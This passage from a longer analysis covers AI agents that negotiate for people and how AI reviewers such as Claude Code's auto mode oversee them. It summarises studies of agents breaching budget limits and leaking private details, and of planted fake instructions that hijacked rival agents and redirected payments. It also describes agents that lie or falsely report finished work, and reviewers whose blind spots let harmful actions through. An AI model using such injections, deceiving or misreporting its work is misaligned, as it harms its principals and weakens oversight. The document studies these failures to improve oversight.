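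Fershtman and Judd point out that paying a manager to raise a competitor's profits might be illegal, because the purpose would be so obvious. Instructing a shop's proxy, in its system prompt, not to start price wars looks much more innocent. If the same deployer supplies both shops' proxies, it could put that instruction in both prompts, or train the model to behave that way everywhere.

A ban on proxies reading or making commitments to each other would prevent some of this, but it would also rule out the agreements between Ruth and Maya and between the two countries. A more selective rule would let competition authorities inspect the commitments that proxies offer each other and prohibit those that leave customers paying more. That could work for a short program. It would be much harder if the tendency to avoid competing hard on price came from the model's training, because inspectors couldn't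 find it in a line of code.

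## What experiments with bargaining proxies have found

Proxies built on language models sometimes accept deals they were told to refuse, or give away an advantage they could have used, whereas game theorists usually assume that players know their payoffs and calculate correctly. Researchers have measured how often models make these mistakes by having them bargain with each other, nearly always over imaginary goods.

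### A market for real belongings

In Anthropic's Project Deal, 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office let Claude buy and sell real goods for them in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's standing instructions. Each person had a $100 budget, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

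The agents posted advertisements, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system. Once trading began, nobody could advise an agent or approve a sale. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The owners then met to hand over the goods. One man received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. One agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, falsely wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. Muse's message that Robb was at the door was a similar invention.

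The company ran four versions of the market at the same time and didn't tell participants how the versions differed. In two versions, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

The researchers compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two versions of the experiment. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of a typical price. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

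People in the mixed markets were assigned Opus at random, so the gaps can't come from keen hagglers choosing the better model. But the deals that took place weren't a random sample. If Opus agents found more eager buyers, part of the gap comes from picking whom to deal with rather than from haggling, though that distinction probably matters little to the people who got more money.

The results are fairly strong evidence about these two models in this office, but much weaker evidence about trading between strangers. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude, traded with colleagues and spent their employer's money. Nobody was running a business or trying to trick the other agents. For similar reasons, the share of participants who said they would pay for such a service, 46%, is probably higher than it would be among the public.

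### Whether proxies keep to their limits

A price limit is one of the easiest parts of a mandate to test. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, collected the retail prices of 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and properties, and had a language model estimate what each had cost the seller. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its budget and had instructions to refuse any price above it, while the seller's agent also knew the cost and had instructions to refuse any price below it.

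Nine models played both roles against each other over 50 of the products, with five budgets that ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget no price could satisfy both sides, so the agents should have walked away. Here is how often five of the models broke their limits:

| Model | Buyer's agent went over budget | Seller's agent sold below cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
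| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

These figures are averages over all five budgets. No buyer's agent overspent when its budget covered the full retail price, so the rates were higher for buyers with less money. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on a $1,000 iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900.

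Agents also made bad purchases within their budgets. When the budget was above the retail price, the weaker models sometimes paid more than retail. Typically, the seller's agent asked about the budget, the buyer's agent revealed it despite instructions to avoid doing so, and the seller's agent then asked for about that much. In other negotiations, the buyer's agent kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until the negotiation reached its 30-round limit.

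Agents with bigger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Part of this gap probably arises because a buyer with little money can complete a deal only at a large discount. But Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with plenty of money tended to accept the first price within their budget. Daniel might therefore do better to keep his $280 limit in a separate program and give his proxy a lower target.

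All nine models are now more than a year and a half old. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested newer models, alongside some of the same age, in 9,840 simulated negotiations between an agent for a shop and an agent for its supplier. The agents had to agree on how many units the shop would order and what it would pay in total. Each unit cost the supplier $30 to make, and the shop could sell it for $60. Only the shop's agent knew whether customers would want about 80 units or about 40. Both agents had instructions to refuse any contract they expected to lose money on.

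The nine models were a top, a middle and a basic model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the basic ones signed loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle ones in 0.6% and the top ones in none. When the top models bargained against each other, 3 of 1,440 contracts lost money for one side. Those top models are about a year old, so the best proxies may now rarely break a limit of this kind, though cheap ones may still do so often.

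GPT-4o-mini overspent least often in Zhu and colleagues' study, but it signed loss-making contracts in 36.2% of Liang and Xu's negotiations, more than any other model. A likely explanation is that the model can compare a budget directly with the price, whereas the shop has to work out its own limit. Suppose a shop can sell about 40 units at $60 each but orders 60 at $45 each. The price per unit looks good, but the shop pays $2,700 and takes in about $2,400. In 109 of the 138 loss-making cases, the shop had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

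So the kind of code that enforces Ruth's $200 floor can't enforce every limit. If she had told the proxy to refuse any deal that left her worse off than keeping the bicycle, the code would have to estimate what the bicycle was worth to her, which is the kind of judgement she sent the proxy to make.

### Whether the better model wins

In Zhu and colleagues' study, better models mostly got better deals. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. When a weaker model replaced one side, it paid 1% to 2% more as the buyer or got 7% to 14% less as the seller. A 2% overpayment on a $30,000 car would cost the consumer $600.

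OpenAI's o3 bargained hardest, giving the smallest discounts as a seller and winning the largest as a buyer, but it closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 conceded a little more, closed more deals, and made the highest total profit.

Liang and Xu found a similar advantage between two models from one company. The better model, GPT-5.2, took a larger share of the joint gain than the smaller GPT-5-mini, whether it was selling or buying. GPT-5-mini got 35% of the gain as the buyer, while GPT-5.2 got 52% as the buyer.

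Between companies the pattern was less consistent. Against the other two top models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain as a seller, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. All three were their makers' best models, so buying one company's most expensive proxy doesn't guarantee a good result against another company's.

The later matches suggest that Qwen3-Max was mainly a poor seller. Testing it only against itself would not have revealed this. When it bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took 91% of the gain, which made the model look like an excellent buyer.

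In two studies, giving agents a better understanding of the other side didn't help them much, so this may not be why better models win. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, they gave one side a ranked list of what the other side cared about. Agents with the list described the other side's priorities accurately in their reasoning, but sellers with it did worse than sellers without it.

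The sellers tended to use the list to please the buyer. If Ruth's proxy learned that Daniel badly needed the bicycle by Friday, it could offer Friday delivery in return for another $20. The agents in the study often made such concessions without asking for anything in return. Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to write down, before every offer, what it would give and what it would ask for in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than the agents' priorities did.

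*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in bargaining over groceries and household goods. In trials where only one side knew the other's limit, the uninformed side got 58% to 70% of the gain, whichever model was playing and whichever side was uninformed. Game theory predicts the opposite, that the informed side should get most of the gain.

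The opening offers explain why. Suppose Ruth's proxy is told that Daniel can pay $280, but his proxy isn't told that her floor is $200. His proxy opens at $170, and hers opens at $260, which is within his limit. If both give ground equally, they meet at $215, and Daniel gets $65 of the $80 gain because his proxy unknowingly opened below Ruth's floor. In about two thirds of trials, uninformed agents opened with an offer the other side could never have accepted.

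*LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four language models with human negotiators, goes further and concludes that better models don't negotiate better. People adapted to their opponents, while the models opened at extremes and aimed for fixed points whatever their bargaining position. The paper's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the price gaps in Project Deal. The studies may be measuring different abilities, since an agent can do well in an office market by finding buyers, following instructions and avoiding silly mistakes, without being a good strategist.

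### What instructions can change

In Project Deal, people who asked for an aggressive agent gained little from it. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews. After the researchers adjusted for that, the advantage was about $1 and could have been due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive agents didn't pay less either. The ruthless agents in Project Swap also gained hardly anything.

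*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, led by researchers at MIT, in which instructions had a better chance of affecting the results. More than 250 entrants wrote instructions for an agent and could test and revise them in practice negotiations over a used lamp and a rental agreement. In the final, each agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. The competition produced more than 180,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in skill had to come from the entrants' instructions.

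A language model scored the instructions for *warmth*, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warm agents reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, where each side could concede on one issue to gain on another, they also earned more points overall. When there was a deal, though, warm agents got a smaller share, while dominant agents got a larger one.

Some made-up numbers show how both can be true. A warm proxy that closes nine sales in ten and gains $35 on each averages $31.50 per attempt. A domineering one that gains $50 on each sale but closes only six in ten averages $30. Which is better depends on how easily Ruth can find another buyer.

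MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. The Art of the Deal had instructions to care only about winning, and other agents kept walking away from it. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get as much value as it could. It did well for itself, and its opponents thought well of it. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working out its aims, how much each issue mattered and when it would walk away, and it kept this analysis hidden.

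The evidence for warmth is weaker than the large number of negotiations makes it look. Entrants chose their own style, so those who wrote warm instructions may also have written clearer ones. The judges also counted the other agent's satisfaction towards the final ranking, which helped pleasant agents. Each negotiation was a single encounter, and the agents all ran on one small model from 2024.

Liang and Xu found a much larger effect from telling both agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each side as the talks went on. When each extra round cut the deal's value by 10% for the buyer and 60% for the seller, buyers got 71% of the gain. When the figures were reversed, buyers got 40%. In theory, those shares should have been 91% and 13%, so the models' deals seem to tend towards an even split.

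A principal can set this figure higher or lower than her real cost of waiting. With five of the nine models, a patient buyer would have earned more by telling the agent she was less patient than she was. Here too, an unfaithful copy of the principal may serve her better. But Liang and Xu picked the best setting after seeing the results, so a fresh test would probably show smaller gains. Sellers whose cost of waiting was low generally did best by telling the agent the truth.

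### Manipulation and private information

One agent in the MIT competition haggled normally but also sent messages posing as instructions from the system running the negotiation. These messages got opposing agents to disclose the offers they were willing to make. The agent was among the best at winning value for itself, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction. A human negotiator would probably have ignored such a message. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that negotiation theory, which comes from studying people, barely covers this tactic.

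In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) measured manipulation across a whole market of up to 100 imaginary customers and 300 imaginary businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular meal at a restaurant with parking. If the meal's average price was $10, getting both the meal and the parking was worth $20 to her, and getting anything less was worth nothing. Her agent could gain $11 for her by paying $9 at the right restaurant, or lose $9 by paying the same at one without parking.

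Some businesses added false claims to their descriptions, such as awards they hadn't won, invented reviews, or warnings that competitors would poison their customers. Others inserted text written to look like instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by either tactic. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and the fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

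Even honest businesses could exploit the agents' strong preference for the first proposal they received, which every model tested chose 60% to 100% of the time. With such agents, a restaurant gains more by replying quickly than by improving its food. More choice also made results worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its figure is probably too pessimistic. In the terms of delegation games, these were failures of capability, because nobody had given the agents a reason to serve anyone but their customers.

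More recent work suggests that images add to the problem. In *When Agents Meet* (2026), Venkit, Wu and colleagues at Salesforce summarise tests in which a seller's agent tried to talk a buyer's agent out of its preferred product. Adding images made commercial persuasion about 17% more effective. Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses, so it would be useful for an outside group, which has more reason to look for failures, to replicate the result.

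Agents also mislead each other without anyone trying to hack them. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, a language model rated the agents' honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the other side at one's own expense). Agents that knew the other side's limit averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. They still got the smaller share.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for making money. The model got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, the two sides gained less in total than before training. Nobody had asked the model to be dishonest, and participants in the Köbis study who turned the dial towards profit did not have to ask for a lie either.

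A proxy can also harm its principal by revealing too much. *Loose Lips* (2026) tested seven open models in 4,410 conversations between two agents. The agents had to share what a task required while withholding personal information that didn't belong in that setting. For example, a landlord's agent may need to know Ruth's income, but not why she sees a doctor. Agents leaked up to three times as much in six-turn conversations as in one-turn ones, and the models that were better at the task leaked more.

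So the better models were more reliable about price limits in one set of experiments and less reliable about private information in another. This may be because a model can check a price against a number but has to judge each disclosure separately, and because a more helpful answer usually contains more information. *Loose Lips* tested only the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, so the best current proxies may do better. Still, Ruth's and Daniel's proxies exchanged forty messages, which gave hers many chances to mention something it shouldn't.

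### Whether principals notice

Most of these experiments can't show whether people notice a bad deal, because there was nobody to notice it.

| Study | Principals | Goods and money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Project Deal | 69 employees | Their own belongings and real payments |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Competition entrants | Imaginary, with prizes for the best agents |
| Zhu and colleagues | None | Real retail prices, but no sales |
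| Liang and Xu | None | Imaginary |
| Bansal and colleagues | Invented customers | Imaginary |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Invented buyers and sellers | Imaginary |

In Project Deal, the company showed participants their results from all four markets before revealing which one was real or which model had represented them. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Ratings of unfairness to opposite sides can average out to about 4, but there was no sign that people thought Haiku had treated them worse.

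Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. So the ranking doesn't show that Opus made people happier, but 28 people are too few to rule it out. The true share who preferred Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%.

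The 11 people weren't necessarily mistaken, either. They were ranking everything they had bought and sold, and the agents bought different things in different markets. Someone could reasonably prefer the market in which she overpaid by $3 for a book she loved. The fairness ratings concern individual deals, so they are better evidence that people failed to notice the price gap.

Outside an experiment, it would be harder for users to notice that a weaker model had got them a worse deal. The owner of the folding bicycle could compare a sale at $38 with a sale at $65. An ordinary user would see only the $38, which might seem fine for a broken bicycle. Somebody would have to rerun the negotiation with a better model to find out what it would have got. The deployer could do this cheaply, but it has little reason to tell customers on its cheapest plan how much they lost.

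## Overseeing AI through another AI

Ruth could learn a good deal about her proxy by reading all forty messages, even without a second sale to compare, and she might do that once. But agents write faster than people read, and someone with a job may have several agents working at the same time. So people are having AI do the checking too.

### How much there is to read

Anthropic has measured the problem in its own offices. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need about half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department:

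| Department | Hours to read one week of an employee's agent output |
| --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

These estimates use a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, reading about 6.4 million words takes 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

Few offices are like this yet, and nobody needs to read every word an agent writes to oversee it. Much of a programming agent's output, for example, is intermediate work that doesn't matter if the finished program runs properly. But a reader who skips most of the output needs a way to decide what to skip.

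The agents also compete for attention. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions at Anthropic waiting for a person. Hochstein quotes an engineer who complained that agents ask for help like children who sound just as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't examine whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Even if keeping them busy doesn't matter, somebody with five agents waiting has a reason to approve requests quickly.

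People can watch an AI closely and still miss what matters. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents. They sorted the complaints into 23 kinds of failure, then asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of them. The more serious users thought a kind of failure was, the harder they expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). They rated flattery as easy to spot, and 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. They rated bypassing a security control as serious and hard to spot.

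Some of that correlation may arise because people consider hidden failures more serious. The counts of people who had experienced each failure are also unreliable for hidden ones, because people can't report failures they never noticed. Only 1 of 14 people knew of an agent exposing private information. Matt Robb would also have said he knew of no such case until the buyer arrived at his door.

### A reviewer in daily use

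Claude Code, the programming agent that Anthropic used in its trial with analysts, used to ask its user before running most commands. In *auto mode*, a second model "reviews actions instead of you", according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In August 2026 the company began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced that most of its other apps would follow.

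Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI reviewer that checks a coding agent's actions. The agent can read files without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because the user can undo those edits. For riskier actions, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons step by step before deciding. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to step in.

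In March 2026 the company reported these error rates:

| Test | Number of actions | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

The 17% comes from the most realistic test of the danger, but that test covered only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

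In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. To judge an action, a reviewer has to work out what the user authorised, which is what the agent got wrong.

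Because most actions are harmless, false alarms can outnumber real ones even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The reviewer blocks about 8 of the 10, along with 40 harmless actions. If it referred every block to the user, five out of six referrals would be false alarms, and she would soon be approving by reflex again. That is a good reason to let the agent try another way before involving her.

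Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the reviewer with people. The company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed level.

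Adding a person to the software reviewer raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. They would have caught about 16 if they had been as good at catching those as the rest, so the commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people too.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files may do better. In real use, though, people approve 97% of these requests. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, another model found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each mode.

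People are less passive when the agent shows them a whole plan, and they reject 39% of these plans. A plan is probably easier to compare with what they wanted than a single command is. Ruth may do better to check how her proxy intends to sell the bicycle than to approve each of its messages. For high-stakes changes to working systems, the company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

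### What gets lost between the agent and the person

Suppose Ruth has a reviewer that must hold back any message containing her address. A buyer asks whether she lives near the library, and her selling AI replies that she is in the yellow house opposite. The reviewer finds no street name or number and releases the message. That evening Ruth reads the summary "Two buyers interested. No private details shared," and has no reason to do anything.

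In this case, the agent acted, a reviewer judged what it did, a summary reached Ruth, and she responded. Something can go wrong at each step.

An agent's record of its work may differ from what it did. In about 10% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found, an agent reported something it hadn't done. One claimed to have updated 15 files when it had updated 14. Auto mode reads the agent's commands instead of relying on its reports, but it misses other facts. If an agent cancels job 123, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked that number up or invented it.

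The reviewer can also mistake an agent's instruction for the user's. When one agent delegates a task to another, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's normally would, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Anthropic therefore has its reviewer check the delegation when it happens, while it is still clear that the user didn't write the instruction.

Ruth's summary presented the reviewer's mistake as a reassuring fact. Summaries are especially likely to do this because a reviewer leaves out whatever it considers unimportant, including its own mistakes. Mittal and colleagues suggest organising the full log by what the user asked for and attaching direct evidence such as screenshots. If the log had listed every message that mentioned where Ruth lives under the heading "keep my address private", she could have spotted the yellow house in a few seconds. But some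 system would have to recognise that the yellow house belonged under that heading.

Even when the summary is good, Ruth may approve by reflex, answer too late, or answer only what the proxy asked. The agent and the reviewer must also both work out what she means by a correction such as "be more careful about where I live". When Mittal and colleagues asked people what they would do differently after a failure, the most common answer (36%) was to change the agent's instructions. This can help with a failure the user knows about. One user had turned to direct oversight, habitually reading the actual changes to a program rather than trusting the agent's account of them.

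### How many errors survive

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks and makes an error in 50 of them, or 5%. A reviewer catches 80% of the errors and sends those 40 tasks back for correction. It passes the other 960 tasks, 10 of which contain errors. A person checks a random 10% of the passed tasks and spots every error in them, so on average she finds one. The chain reduces the number of errors from 50 to about 9, and she has to check only 96 tasks.

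Suppose half of the errors are invisible to the reviewer because it shares the agent's blind spots. In Ruth's case, both AIs took "address" to mean a street and a number. The reviewer catches 80% of the 25 errors it can see, which is 20. It misses the other 5 and all 25 it can't see, so 30 errors pass. The person finds 3 of these, leaving about 27.

To get back to 9 survivors by checking more, she would have to inspect 70% of the tasks that pass, or 686 instead of 98. Adding another reviewer might be cheaper, but only if it is of the right kind:

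| Reviewers | Errors that pass | Errors that survive a 10% check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, with no shared blind spots | 10 | 9 |
| One that can't see half the errors | 30 | 27 |
| Two that can't see the same half | 26 | about 23 |
| One that can't see half, then one that catches 80% of everything | 6 | about 5 |

Of the 30 errors that the first reviewer missed, a second reviewer with the same blind spots catches 4 of the 5 visible ones and none of the other 25. A reviewer with different weaknesses catches 24 of the 30. So anyone choosing a reviewer should consider how much its mistakes overlap with the agent's, as well as how often it makes them. A test on errors that the testers thought of in advance won't measure this overlap well, because the testers may have the same blind spots.

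*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that AI models' mistakes overlap. It compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one large set of results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than by chance. The overlap was greater among the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Buying the reviewer from another company may therefore help less than one would hope. However, answering multiple-choice questions is quite different from judging whether a message reveals where Ruth lives, so the 60% figure can't be used to estimate the overlap there.

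The person in the example is also better than most at spotting errors. If she spotted only 13.6% of the errors in what she checked, as the testers did, her 10% check would remove fewer than one of the 30.

### Who reviews the reviewer

There is an argument that none of this arithmetic gets to the root of the trouble:

1. Ruth needs someone to oversee her selling AI because it may make mistakes, misread her, or serve its deployer.
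2. Her reviewer is an AI too, and each of these is just as true of it.
3. So someone must oversee the reviewer.
4. If Ruth does it, she needs the attention she was trying to save. If another AI does it, premise 2 applies to that AI as well.
5. So indirect oversight only moves the problem.

Rauba and colleagues support premise 2 with their analysis of systems in which a supervising AI gives tasks to other AIs. The supervisor sees what they hand in but not everything they read or did, so it faces the same problems of hidden information and hidden action as a human principal. Letting it watch more of their work helps only if it can check that work with little effort. If Ruth relies on such a supervisor, its reports to her may leave out things that it didn't see and the other AIs didn't report.

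One reply is that checking can be much easier than doing. It may take hours to find the combination of a lock and only seconds to try it. A reviewer doesn't need to know how to sell a bicycle to see that $190 is below Ruth's floor. But it can't easily check that $240 was the best price available, because it would have to approach the other buyers again. It also couldn't catch the shopping agent that hid the $425 offer without repeating the search. Checking is easy when the result itself shows whether it is right, but Ruth often cares about what else could have happened, which the result doesn't show.

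A reviewer can also be trained differently from the agent and focus on a single question, and its makers can test it on thousands of cases where they know the answer. It doesn't have to be more trustworthy than the agent. If the agent errs on 5% of tasks and the reviewer misses 20% of those errors, 1% of tasks end in an undetected error. The chain of reviewers checking reviewers can end when the remaining risk is small enough to accept. This argument is weaker if the agent and reviewer share blind spots, because the reviewer would then miss more than 20% of the errors that matter most.

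The reply is weakest on the deployer, which Premise 1 also mentioned. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and its reviewer, and Meta makes both Muse and Sentinel. A company that wanted its shopping agent to favour a partner would have no reason to build a reviewer that objected. Auto mode looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and overpaying by $25 is none of these. Ruth would need a reviewer from someone with no stake in the sale.

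People can also audit samples, which ends the regress with a person. Such audits are more useful for measuring errors than for catching them. In the example with shared blind spots, Ruth's 10% check would remove only 3 of the 30 errors. But if she found 3 errors in the 98 tasks she checked, she could estimate that about 3% of what the reviewer passes is wrong, when she had expected about 1%. She could then replace the reviewer or take the riskiest tasks away from the agent.

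The sample has to come from the original records, since a sample of the reviewer's summaries would only show that the reviewer is consistent. Sampling also works badly for catching rare disasters. If one task in 1,000 would empty Ruth's bank account, a 10% sample misses it nine times out of ten. Even a sample of 98 tasks with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

The argument therefore shows that a reviewer doesn't make trust unnecessary, because somebody or something at the top of the chain has to be trustworthy without another AI's approval. But it isn't a good argument against using reviewers, since the same reasoning would count against auditors, inspectors and courts of appeal, which reduce mistakes even though they make some themselves.

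### Christiano's ideal

In the arguments so far, the reviewer is at most about as capable as the agent. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has explored how the overseer could remain more capable than the agent.

In 2014 he proposed *approval-directed agents*. For each action it could take, an approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate that action if she thought about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Most other designs give an agent a goal and let it work out how to reach it.

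Suppose Ruth's proxy is deciding how to answer a buyer who asks about the brakes. If its goal is to get as much money as possible, a lie may score well unless somebody has forbidden it. If it is approval-directed, the lie scores badly as long as Ruth would disapprove of it, even if nobody wrote a rule. The same goes for resisting a correction or hiding a mistake. Ruth doesn't have to define a good sale in advance, because the proxy needs only her opinion of the next step.

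The proxy predicts these ratings, because asking her for them every time would use up her attention. All of the earlier discussion of fidelity therefore applies. Here the proxy has to get her view on reflection right, which is the hardest of the four targets to check.

A deeper problem is that Ruth may be unable to judge the action, however long she thinks. If the proxy drafts a 40-page contract, she might approve a harmful clause because it sounds reasonable, or reject a good one because she doesn't understand it. An agent that seeks her approval will then be limited by her understanding, or will learn to do things that merely look good to her.

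Christiano proposes giving the overseer help. Suppose Ruth has ten minutes to judge the contract and can ask assistants five smaller questions, such as what clause 12 would cost her if the buyer paid late. Each assistant does what Ruth would do with ten minutes and five assistants of its own. Because the process is recursive, Christiano gives it a recursive name, *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH".

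If she has three levels of assistants below her, her answer draws on 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 ten-minute periods, or 26 hours of careful thought. The idea is to avoid spending those hours by training an AI to predict what a person with assistants would answer, using that AI as the assistants in the next round, and repeating. This reverses the regress, because each overseer can consult the AIs from the round before and should be more capable than any one of them.

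This process is an ideal, and two of its assumptions are doubtful. Some questions may not divide into ten-minute pieces. For example, someone judging whether a long negotiation was fair may need to keep all of it in mind. Mistakes in the pieces can also carry through to the final answer. If each of the 156 steps has a 2% chance of error, the chance that none goes wrong is 0.98¹⁵⁶, or about 4%. The process would need a way to find and correct mistakes, such as asking the same question in several ways, but shared blind spots would hinder that too.

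Experiments have tested smaller versions of the idea. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code written by another model. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its criticism to that of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. So people helped mainly by discarding false alarms, which fits the finding that they added little to what auto mode's reviewer caught.

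Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate instead, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two AIs that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose between them. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. When the judges were weaker AI models, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Ruth could similarly have one AI defend her proxy's deal while another made the best case it could against it.

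These models are now old. Better ones should make better critics but also more convincing advocates, so it isn't obvious that the judge would do better with them. In both experiments the researchers could tell which answers were right, because the code had a bug or the story settled the question. The experiments show that AI can help people judge things that are hard to see but have a definite answer.

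### The proxy as a filter

Besides reporting what Ruth's own agents did, a proxy decides what reaches her from everyone else. If 40 people write about the bicycle, it might show her 3 of their messages and a line about the rest.

A filter of this kind can let through a message that manipulates Ruth or hold back one she would have wanted. The second mistake is harder to discover because she sees no sign that a message was blocked. By contrast, when auto mode blocks a harmless command, the agent has to find another way, and the user may notice the delay. To catch wrongly blocked messages, Ruth would have to sample the ones the filter withheld as well as audit the ones it passed.

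Christiano has imagined a future in which automated systems look at most messages before he does, and tell him what effect each is meant to have and whether to read it. In an online discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, raised the case of an attacker who instructs his AI to talk with Christiano, perhaps for years, and, without alerting his filter, get him to adopt some ideology and spread it to his friends. Wei Dai asked how the filter could tell this from an ordinary conversation about what is right.

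Christiano thought that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. If the attacker's AI writes many messages and picks the one it predicts will mislead him most, an equally capable filter can make the same prediction. The filter could then explain the error if the message makes a false claim, or help him stick to whatever policy he has on threats if the message is a threat.

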